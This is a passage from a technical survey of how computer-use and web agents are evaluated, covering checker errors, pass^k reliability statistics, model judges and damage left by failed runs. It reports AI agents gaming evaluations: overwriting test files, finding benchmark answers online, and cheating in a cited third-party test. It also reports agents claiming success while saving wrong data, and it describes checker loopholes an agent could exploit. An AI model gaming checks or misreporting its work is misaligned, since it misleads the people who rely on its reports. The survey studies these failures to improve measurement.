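|---|---|---|
| The task | Nobody can complete it, or the answer has leaked | An OSWorld task depends on the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery |
| The recorded trajectory | The record omits evidence that a reviewer needs | Without screenshots, two model judges changed 12 and 13 of their verdicts |
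| The checker | It rejects valid work or accepts invalid work | WebArena's checker rejected a correct list of five book recommendations |
| The report | One number hides important differences | An agent that gives up and one that pays with the wrong credit card both score zero |

Dong and colleagues count the verdict on a broken task as wrong because the agent's failure is not evidence about its ability. Such verdicts don't fit neatly into either kind of error, since the agent did fail.

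### The audit of 150 failures

Dong and colleagues selected 158 existing failed runs: 98 browser runs from *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a public collection of 1,302 runs with expert labels, and 60 desktop runs from OSWorld-Verified, 20 from each of three agents. They sampled at random, spreading the runs across agents and, for OSWorld, across applications. They used eight runs to test the labeling instructions and audited the other 150.

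Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labeled every run using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labeled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. If the two groups gave the same label, it was final, and if they disagreed, a majority vote decided. The remaining 46 runs kept the label both models had given.

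| Benchmark | Runs | Checker wrong | Task broken | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that involve images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

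Checker errors account for 10.7% of the verdicts and broken tasks for 4.7%. The 95% interval for the total is 10.4% to 22.0%.

The causes of wrong verdicts differ by benchmark. WebArena's checker compared text too strictly. AssistantBench sent agents to search engines that no longer worked or that demanded a CAPTCHA. OSWorld's scripts missed valid solutions even in the repaired version, for which XLANG Lab had fixed more than 300 problems.

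The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Intervals calculated by the same method show that WorkArena's true rate could be as high as 14% and WebArena's as low as 10%.

The interval also doesn't account for disagreement about what counts as success. The two groups of people agreed on 85.6% of the 104 runs that everyone labeled. One group labeled 20.2% of the benchmark's failure verdicts wrong, the other group and GPT-5.5 each labeled 13.5% wrong, and Claude Sonnet labeled 7.7% wrong. These runs include every case on which the models disagreed, so agreement on ordinary runs is probably higher.

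Of the 122 genuine failures, 39.3% involved poor checking or ignored feedback, 35.2% involved planning errors, and 13.9% involved errors in carrying out an action. The most common specific failure, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen still showed "No Results". The two models' diagnoses agreed only moderately, so these percentages are less reliable than the verdicts.

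The audit sampled only recorded failures, so it can't measure false successes. It therefore can't show whether the benchmarks' overall scores are too low or too high.

### How many points does an agent lose?

Wrong failure verdicts lower an agent's score by their share of all tasks, not their share of failures. If the checker marks 40% of an agent's tasks as failed and 10.7% of those verdicts are wrong, the errors lower the agent's score by about 4.3 percentage points.

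Broken tasks make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. If 3% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, they cause 5% of the failures of an agent that fails 60% of the tasks, but 21% of the failures of an agent that fails 14%. The best models now fail 14% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified. Small differences near the top of a leaderboard may therefore have little to do with ability.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the checker's error in points on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks. GPT-5.5 attempted all the tasks in four setups, and reviewers examined every run that the checker had marked as failed. They overturned a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements, and they didn't accept the agent's own notes as proof.

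| Setup | Step limit | Passed by the checker | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid | 15 | 49 | 58 |
| Memory aid and written guidance | 15 | 49 | 61 |
| Memory aid | 25 | 43 | 57 |
| Memory aid and written guidance | 25 | 51 | 63 |

The review added 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points to the scores. Between 8% and 11% of the recorded failures were wrongly marked, roughly half the rate that Dong and colleagues found in their 23 WebArena runs. Common causes were correct answers in an unexpected format and agents that reached a valid result but ended the run in a way the checker didn't accept.

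The corrections also change a comparison between setups. In the checker's scores, the agent with only the memory aid completed six fewer tasks with a limit of 25 steps than with a limit of 15. After the review, the difference was one task. A developer relying on the original scores might have concluded that extra steps were harmful.

### Credit for work the agent didn't do

*AgentRewardBench* compares the verdicts of rule-based checkers with expert labels. The checkers had a precision of 83.8%, so about 16% of the runs they passed were failures according to the experts. Their recall was 55.9%, so they rejected about 44% of the runs the experts considered successful. Overall, the checkers were too strict, recording about two thirds as many successes as the experts did.

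Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help find such errors. It has three parts:

- Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark aims to test. Developers should clear out data from earlier runs, keep answers out of the agent's reach, freeze the environment, and write a program that solves the task to prove it's possible.
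- Outcome validity means that the checker passes a run if and only if the agent did the task. A checker that compares text must recognize equivalent wording and words like "not", and must not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. One that compares states must accept every valid final state and look for unwanted changes elsewhere.
- Good reporting means publishing the data and code, estimating the effect of known flaws, giving statistical uncertainty, and comparing the results with suitable baselines.

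Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

The best-known case is τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes these tasks and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. An agent that sends the customer the whole database passes another 2% of the tasks, because the checker looks only for certain text somewhere in the reply.

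Not every airline score is 38 points too high, because a good agent also leaves the database unchanged in these tasks, but for the right reason. An agent that passes 80% of tasks must have passed at least two thirds of those that require more than doing nothing. The flaw matters most for weak agents and for comparisons between cautious and active ones. A stricter checker could also require the agent to look up the ticket and explain the refusal.

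The other cases vary in how much they affect ordinary scores:

- In WebArena, the checker ignored irrelevant material added to a correct answer, and a model judge accepted empty replies to impossible tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.
- In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, agents could overwrite the test files. An agent could score 100% without completing any job, but only by tampering with the tests.
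- KernelBench tests code for graphics processors. It varied the numbers it fed to the code but not the shape or memory layout of the data, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit security flaws in websites. For one kind of attack, it gave credit if the word "SLEEP" appeared in a database log, whether or not the command ran. This raised scores by 32.5%.

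Zhu and colleagues also found a large underestimate. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

### What WebArena Verified changed

*WebArena Verified* keeps WebArena's copied websites but revises the tasks and checkers. Its developers at the software company ServiceNow reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected reference answers.

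One original task was to give the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. Agents gave addresses in different formats, which the checker couldn't compare reliably. The new version, described in ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, requires the name, state and zip code in separate fields.

Agents now output the type of task they performed (retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page) and whether they succeeded. The checker then compares dates, prices and other data by meaning, so "Jan" matches "January". The checker no longer uses a model to judge answers or searches them for a piece of text.

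These changes also remove some false successes. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes an agent that should retrieve data but only opens the page containing it. The original checker could pass this run because the agent reached the right page, but the new one fails it.

For tasks that change a website, the checker reads a record of the traffic between the browser and the site. Researchers who correct a checker can therefore regrade old runs without running the agent again.

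The revised benchmark reduced false failures by about 11% for the one baseline agent its developers tested. That is too little evidence to predict how another agent's score would change, especially since stricter checks can also lower scores. The benchmark's "Hard" subset grew from 137 tasks in the paper to 258 in ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), so scores on it need a version number.

The traffic check has introduced a new kind of false failure for agents that bypass the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, an agent that can call a website's programming interface directly. Baya can create a requested forum post without sending the browser request that the check requires, so the check counts the success as a failure. The researchers went back to checking the resulting page or answer for such tasks.

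### The same model with a different harness

Comparisons can mislead even when the verdicts are correct. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks with shared evaluation software. The project involved 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000.

The best harness depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of live websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI models with SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one of them would have favored one company's models. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark also tended to beat a general-purpose one, winning 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific papers and 11 of 12 on a set of software bugs.

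Cost varied much more than success rate. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, but their success rates differed by two percentage points. Both the model and the harness changed, so the difference in cost can't be attributed to the harness alone. More reasoning left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. The models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current ones, but a leaderboard without costs still wouldn't show differences like these.

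Kapoor and colleagues then used a model to search the logs for suspicious behavior, and people checked a sample of what it flagged. On AssistantBench, there were eight cases in which an agent found the benchmark's answers online. In a flight-booking task, an agent used the wrong credit card. (Whether agents cheat deliberately is a separate question.)

In the logs, Kapoor and colleagues also found that a harness in the official τ-bench code included worked examples taken from the benchmark's own tasks. By then they had already paid for the runs, whose results they excluded.

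In about 40% of failed runs on three of the benchmarks, the agent encountered at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. This suggests that many recorded failures are worth checking, but it isn't an estimate of how many verdicts are wrong, since an agent may overcome an obstacle and then fail for another reason.

### How well do model judges agree with people?

Early model judges passed too many failed runs. In *AgentRewardBench*, no judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. Human experts agreed with one another 89.3% of the time.

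Newer judges are much more accurate. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Universal Verifier, which agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. It wrongly passes 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge, an older judge, and at least 45% for the judge from WebVoyager, a web benchmark.

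The Universal Verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, so it can't tailor them to what the agent did. For each criterion, it selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole run. It scores the run with and without this evidence to catch claims that the screenshots don't support. A separate pass looks for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

It also scores the agent's conduct and the outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but has no password for the shop can earn full marks for conduct, even though the user didn't get the product. This helps to distinguish an obstacle in the environment from a mistake by the agent.

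Even a small rate of false successes can be serious on a hard benchmark. Suppose an agent completes 10% of the tasks, and a judge passes all of those but also 8% of the failures. The recorded score is 17.2%, and more than 40% of the recorded successes are false.

Judges also do better when they can inspect the environment themselves. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 516 runs involving web research, files, databases and office software. Access to tools and to the final environment raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.13, but only to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. The judges with this access used GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, so stronger models might do better.

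A judge may need access to more than the screen. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a judge that explores the software and can decline to give a verdict. When the judge could use only the graphical interface on AndroidWorld, it reached a verdict in 45% of runs, and 87.9% of those verdicts were correct. A benchmark that counted the undecided runs as failures would miss more than 40% of the successful runs. As with *OSWorld-Pro*'s judge, a single accuracy figure can hide the cases a judge handles badly.

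### Why the four properties make checking harder

Cross-application tasks have a larger number of acceptable final states. An agent that moves the meeting with Dana might edit the calendar entry or delete it and create a new one, and it might notify Dana through the calendar or by email. If three applications each allow three acceptable results, there are up to 27 combinations. Some may be inconsistent, such as 16:30 in the calendar but 14:30 in the email, so checking each application separately isn't enough.

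Checkpoints sometimes penalize valid routes, and they also give the checker more chances to make a mistake. If each of 27 checks wrongly rejects correct work 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, a flawless run fails strict completion about 24% of the time.

When a task includes hidden information, the correct result can depend on what happened during the run. If a simulated user says that Dana is free until 18:00 when its instructions give 17:00, an agent that believes the user will book the wrong time. The checker will count this as the agent's error unless someone reads the conversation. Changes during a run cause a similar problem. If the airline's second email arrives after the agent has finished, the agent's earlier answer was right, so the checker must use the email's arrival time as well as its contents.

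With dynamic configuration, a benchmark has too many correct answers to review by hand. People could review all 812 tasks in WebArena, but not each of DigiWorld's 3.2 million combinations. Developers instead have to test the program that generates the answers, and an error in one template can affect thousands of instances.

Variation doesn't have to make verdicts unreliable. WorkArena's tasks vary, yet it was the only benchmark in the 150-run audit with no confirmed wrong verdicts. Its checker reads the company's records directly, and its oracles help catch broken tasks. But its tasks are also easier to check because they are all on a single website, and 24 runs are too few to show that its verdicts are always right.

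## How often does an agent succeed when the same task is repeated?

Even a correct verdict covers only one run, and an agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3, an agent built on GPT-5, ten times on each OSWorld task. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so on about 42% of the tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

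### Pass@k and pass^k

Those two figures are pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten runs, and pass^10, the chance that all ten succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is again 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k is p^k. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Since p is unknown, evaluators have to estimate pass^k from c successes in n runs. Imagine drawing k of the n runs at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of possible draws. Of these, C(c, k) contain only successes, so the estimate is

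pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The probability that any given k runs all succeed is p^k, so the estimate is right on average. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, 20 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^3 is about 17%.

Cubing the observed success rate gives 0.6^3, or about 22%, which is too high on average as an estimate of the chance that three runs all succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain why in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Cubing is equivalent to drawing three of the observed runs with replacement, so the same success can be counted up to three times.

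An agent's average success rate doesn't determine its pass^k. Consider two imaginary agents that both average 60%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest | Completes every task 60% of the time |
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 60% | 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 1.7% |

Which agent is better depends on the user. A programmer with a thorough set of tests could run Agent B eight times and keep a version that passes. Someone who can't check the work would do better with Agent A, because they can learn which tasks to do themselves.

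### Why do results differ between runs?

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also looked for the causes of this variation by running each task three times in each condition. They compared conditions with two paired tests, which compare results on the same task so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

McNemar's test counts the tasks whose status changes, where "solved" means that all three runs succeed. If g tasks become solved and l tasks stop being solved, the test statistic is

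χ² = (g − l)² / (g + l)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 30 tasks improve and 10 get worse, the statistic is 10, which is strong evidence of a real change. If 110 improve and 90 get worse, the net gain is still 20 tasks, but the statistic is only 2.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes on each task, so it also picks up a change from one success to two. It ranks the changes by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases.

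These tests can show that a condition made a difference, but not why. The study also applied both tests to 24 comparisons, and about two of those 48 tests would be significant by chance if no condition had any effect.

A language model normally picks each word fragment partly at random. The researchers removed this randomness for three open models, then also gave each agent a fixed plan to follow in every run. The table shows pass^3.

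| Model | Normal | No randomness | No randomness, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Removing the randomness helped two models and hurt the third, but it didn't make any model's results repeatable. Qwen still averaged 29.3% per run, well above its pass^3 of 16.6%. The computer itself probably varies a little between runs, for instance in how quickly a window opens, and a slightly different screenshot can lead to a different action.

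**Cosmetic changes.** Another experiment changed the icons, cursor size, dock position and time zone in two of the three runs, and the wallpaper in one of those two. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which was not significant, and Kimi K2.5's barely changed. The study calls all five changes cosmetic, but a different time zone could affect tasks that involve dates.

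**Clarifications and retries.** A model rewrote each instruction to state what the checker looks for. People then corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions, 20 because the task had become impossible and five because it had become trivial. In a separate experiment, agents got the original instruction but could retry up to five times after a failure. Some got only a notice that they had failed, while others also got a simulated user's explanation of what was wrong.

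| Condition (pass^3) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instruction | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Specific feedback helped all three models more than the bare failure signal did, and the difference was by far the largest for Kimi. Some instructions were ambiguous. When the user asked for Times New Roman as "the default font", GPT-5 changed the open document, but the checker required a change to the setting for all new documents. A real user could have clarified the request in one sentence.

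The simulated user had information from the checker, though, so some of its feedback could not have come from a real user. In one task, Claude turned off "Dim screen when inactive" as asked, but the checker tested a different setting, the inactivity timeout, and the simulated user told Claude that setting's exact name and value. Another task asked for five addresses when its checker would accept only three, so the clarified instruction asked for three. In cases like these, the agent improved by working around a faulty checker. The study doesn't separate such gains from gains that came from resolving real ambiguity.

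Even telling an agent only that it failed gives it a considerable advantage, because a deployed agent gets this information only if someone notices the failure. The retry figures also come from a more lenient test than the others, since each of the three runs could include six attempts.

**Different strategies.** Finally, the researchers kept the clarified instructions and gave each agent a plan drawn from its own earlier runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's dropped to 63.2% and then recovered to 66.2%, slightly below where it started. The researchers suspect Claude didn't improve because it often works through code. The model that wrote the plans followed changes on the screen, so it could miss what the code had done.

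### Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that reliability involves more than repeated success. Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they define twelve measures in four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same.
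- Robustness is whether the agent copes with tool errors, changed data formats and rephrased instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results.

The overall score averages the first three. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 questions in GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 with known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers paraphrased each instruction in five ways, simulated faults in the tools, and changed names and formats in the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

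Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models were much better at estimating their average success rate and broke fewer rules, but they were not much more consistent. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

This finding is narrower than it sounds, because the researchers deliberately designed the measures to be independent of accuracy. For an agent with success rate p_t on task t, outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

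(2p_t − 1)²

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A from the example above scores 1 and Agent B scores 0.04, which seems right. But an agent that completes each task 10% of the time scores 0.64, and so does one that completes each task 90% of the time. Going from 10% to 90% would raise pass^5 from practically zero to 59%, which most users would call a big gain in reliability, but the consistency score would stay the same.

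Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. This is a good reason to measure consistency separately, though consistency isn't a substitute for pass^k. They also respond to a related objection, that a sufficiently capable agent would automatically be reliable. They agree that this holds for a perfect agent, but note that current agents are far from perfect.

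The robustness results are also weaker evidence than they appear. Most models scored near the maximum for handling tool faults, which the software introduced in 20% of calls. But in the published pseudocode, the software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. If the experiment followed that code, the agent saw an error in only about 2% of calls.

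### Repeated runs with current models

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set of repeated runs. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance. The agent talks to a simulated user and changes records through function calls. Each of 18 models attempted each task 20 times.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
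|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are a real example of the difference between Agents A and B. Their averages are within a point of each other, but GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks on every attempt, compared with 68 for Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra also failed 147 tasks on every attempt, compared with 31 for Kimi K3.

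The last column counts only tasks passed 20 times out of 20. The paper calculates pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task passed 19 times gets 36% credit. Kimi K3 scores 17.6% by the paper's method and 13.4% by the one used here.

Some failures in these runs were not the agent's fault, because Thinkingbox counts technical errors as failures. If 1% of runs had a technical error, an agent that never made a mistake would pass all 20 runs on only 82% of tasks. The simulated user's wording also varies across the 20 runs of a task.

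The high pass@20 scores overstate how useful retrying is here, because many failed runs look successful. In about 81% of failed runs, the agent changed at least one record and ended the conversation normally. A user would have to inspect the records to know whether to try again.

Training can make an agent more dependable. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on similar tasks. Its average success on the bank's support tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, and it improved in the other four areas too. Its overall pass@20 barely changed, so the training seems mostly to have helped the model succeed more often at tasks it could already complete occasionally.

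The same split between models appears in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks that each model attempted five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5.

The gap between average success and repeated success is smaller on easier benchmarks. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 90% on τ²-Bench and had a pass^3 of 82%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^3 would have been about 73%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

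### Most leaderboard scores come from one run

Published scores usually can't show how consistently an agent succeeds when a task is repeated. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard has 68 results for models working without extra tools, and 55 of them come from a single run. On the full leaderboard, nine of the top ten results also come from single runs. The table lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for these single-run results, which could be mistaken for perfect consistency, but one run has no spread to measure.

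New benchmarks still run each agent once per task, including *FrontierCS 2* (2026), which tests 12 agents on computer science research and development. One run per task is a reasonable way to estimate average success, especially if the alternative is to test fewer tasks, but it can't be used to estimate pass^k for any k above 1.

Repeating the whole benchmark doesn't help much if the developers publish only the average and its spread. Suppose 42% of OSWorld's 361 tasks, or about 152, were coin flips, and the agent always got the same result on the others. The standard deviation of the overall score would be

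√(152 × 0.25) / 361 ≈ 1.7 percentage points

Yutori lists Agent S3 with GPT-5 at 62.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An agent could have a similar spread even if its results on two fifths of the tasks depended entirely on chance. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score of any model but the most variation within individual tasks.

The same caution applies to *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, in which Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) call their repeated results stable. GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% over five runs of 50 OSWorld tasks, give or take 1.8 points. A score that close to the maximum has less room to vary than GPT-5's did. A user would still want to know whether the same few tasks failed each time.

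### What do 100 runs without a failure show?

A perfect record doesn't mean that an agent never fails. If its failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in 100 independent runs is (1 − q)^100. The highest rate that the record can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)^100 = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

An agent that fails 3% of the time therefore has about a one in twenty chance of a perfect record. A company that used it to process 1,000 expense claims a week would get about 30 wrong.

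| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

When a larger number of runs produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Any failure raises this limit. One failure in 100 runs, for example, raises it from about 3% to about 4.7%. By this standard, a task that Claude Opus 5 passed 20 times out of 20 on Thinkingbox could still have a failure rate of up to 14%.

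Testing alone would take about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs. The checker would also have to be accurate enough to detect a single failure among those runs, and few of the checkers in these benchmarks are that accurate.

If all 100 runs repeat one task, the 3% limit applies only to that task. For the limit to apply to a company's expense claims in general, each run would have to use a different claim, drawn at random from the company's real ones.

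### The same task again, or a new one?

Suppose Agents A and B each receive eight different tasks drawn at random. Agent B has a 0.6^8, or 1.7%, chance of completing all eight. Agent A has the same chance, because each new task has a 60% chance of being one it can do. Agent A's pass^8 of 60% is therefore an advantage only when the same task is repeated.

Repeating one fixed instance of a task measures how much an agent's results vary by chance, while drawing new instances measures how well it handles that kind of task. The two results can differ widely. In AndroidWorld's expense task, for example, an agent always failed with one expense category but often succeeded with others.

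A formula from Milletarì and Kundu explains why extra repeats added so little precision on DigiWorld. For M randomly chosen tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average is

(τ² + w/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variation between runs of the same task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding more runs per task shrinks only the second.

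In one simulated example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds in 48% of the 400 runs. The standard error is 7.3 points, not the 2.5 points obtained by treating the runs as independent. Variation between runs of the same task contributes only about 2 points of uncertainty, and the rest comes from having just 20 tasks.

A benchmark built from templates could report both kinds of reliability. For example, evaluators could draw five instances from each of 100 templates and run each instance five times. They could then publish:

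- the average success rate, with a margin of error based on the differences between templates
- pass^k for repeated runs of the same instance
- pass^k for new instances of the same template, using one run from each instance, so that n in the formula is the number of instances
- the number of instances that the agent always, sometimes and never completed.

If pass^k is much higher for repeated instances than for new ones, the agent's success depends on details such as the expense category, and developers can look for the details that cause failures. If both scores are low and about equal, the agent is inconsistent even when the task stays the same. AppWorld's scenario score is a small step toward this comparison, since it requires success on three variants of a task.

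This design takes 2,500 runs. At $72 each, the cost for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, they would cost $180,000, so benchmarks with very long tasks would have to use fewer runs. I would cut repeats before instances, since two or three runs are enough to reveal a very unsteady agent.

Whatever the design, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum acceptable result for each before testing begins. Otherwise, testers can easily choose a value of k or a threshold that lets the agent pass.

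## What do these benchmarks leave out about deployment?

An agent could do well on a benchmark that rates "full" on all four properties, and a buyer would still not know what it damages when it goes wrong or whether it gets its results honestly. For example, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on 50 selected OSWorld tasks in CUA-SPEEDRUN, by Aggarwal and colleagues, level with the best of the other agents. In a separate test by the AI safety company Gray Swan, it cheated in 62.8% of runs, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). OSWorld's scripts mostly check the final state, so they would rarely reveal this kind of cheating.

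### What a run leaves behind

Strict completion gives all failed runs the same score. An agent that never saves a new patient's details scores zero, and so does one that saves them with the wrong insurance number. Someone only has to repeat the work after the first failure, but after the second, someone has to find the bad record and fix it.

Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, measured this difference on 28 workflows in Windows software. They were developing a system to automate old business programs, which often have no programming interface, so the agent has to click through the same screens as the staff. Domain experts or operational staff confirmed that 18 of the workflows represent real work in offices, dental practices and clinics. The other ten are simpler, such as saving a file in Notepad. Of the 28 workflows, 17 are meant to make a lasting change, while 11 only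 look something up or open a program.

Each run starts in a fresh virtual machine. The software takes a snapshot of the relevant files, database rows and application state, gives the agent up to 15 minutes, and takes a second snapshot. A script then checks the differences between the snapshots against a list of permitted and forbidden changes. Combining the script's result with the agent's own report gives four outcomes.

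| | The agent reports success | The agent fails, stops or runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| The final state is acceptable | Valid success | Valid failure |
| The final state is not acceptable | Invalid success | Invalid failure |

Reintjes and colleagues call the share of runs in the top row "atomicity". In databases, an atomic operation either finishes completely or has no effect. The next table covers runs with expert-written instructions and converts their percentages into numbers of workflows.

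| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

The share of runs with an unacceptable final result ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 to 35.7% for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4's perfect atomicity doesn't show that it is a good agent, since an agent that took no action would also have perfect atomicity. The shared harness may also have been a poor fit for GPT-5.4.

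In 19 of the 24 runs with an unacceptable result, the agent reported success, though Reintjes and colleagues had been worried about failed runs that leave damage. One agent added a new dental patient and returned a plausible record, but the insurance number in the database was 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Kimi K2.5 was wrong in 8 of the 20 runs it reported as successes, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 of 25. An employer with only these reports would have to check every one.

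Whether such an agent is worth using depends on what a bad record costs. Suppose a correct run saves an amount b, a bad one costs c, and a safe failure costs nothing. With s correct runs and u bad ones, the agent is worth using only if

s × b > u × c, or c/b < s/u

For Claude Opus 4.6, s/u is 22/3, so the agent saves time overall only if fixing a bad record takes less than about seven times the time a correct run saves. For Kimi K2.5, the limit is 1.2 times. Correcting a patient's insurance details after a rejected claim could easily take longer than making seven entries by hand.

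Invalid successes include cases where no data was damaged, such as when an agent looks up a patient and returns the wrong record number, and the totals don't separate these from cases of corrupted data. The totals may also miss some damage, because the scripts can't detect it in places they don't monitor. GPT-5.4 had no invalid successes, but with only one run per workflow, its true rate could still be about 10%.

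The instructions had more effect on how much work the agents completed than on how often they left a bad result. Claude Opus 4.6's valid successes fell from 22 to 14 when a model wrote the instructions from a screen recording of an expert. The additional failures were safe, so its bad outcomes stayed at three.

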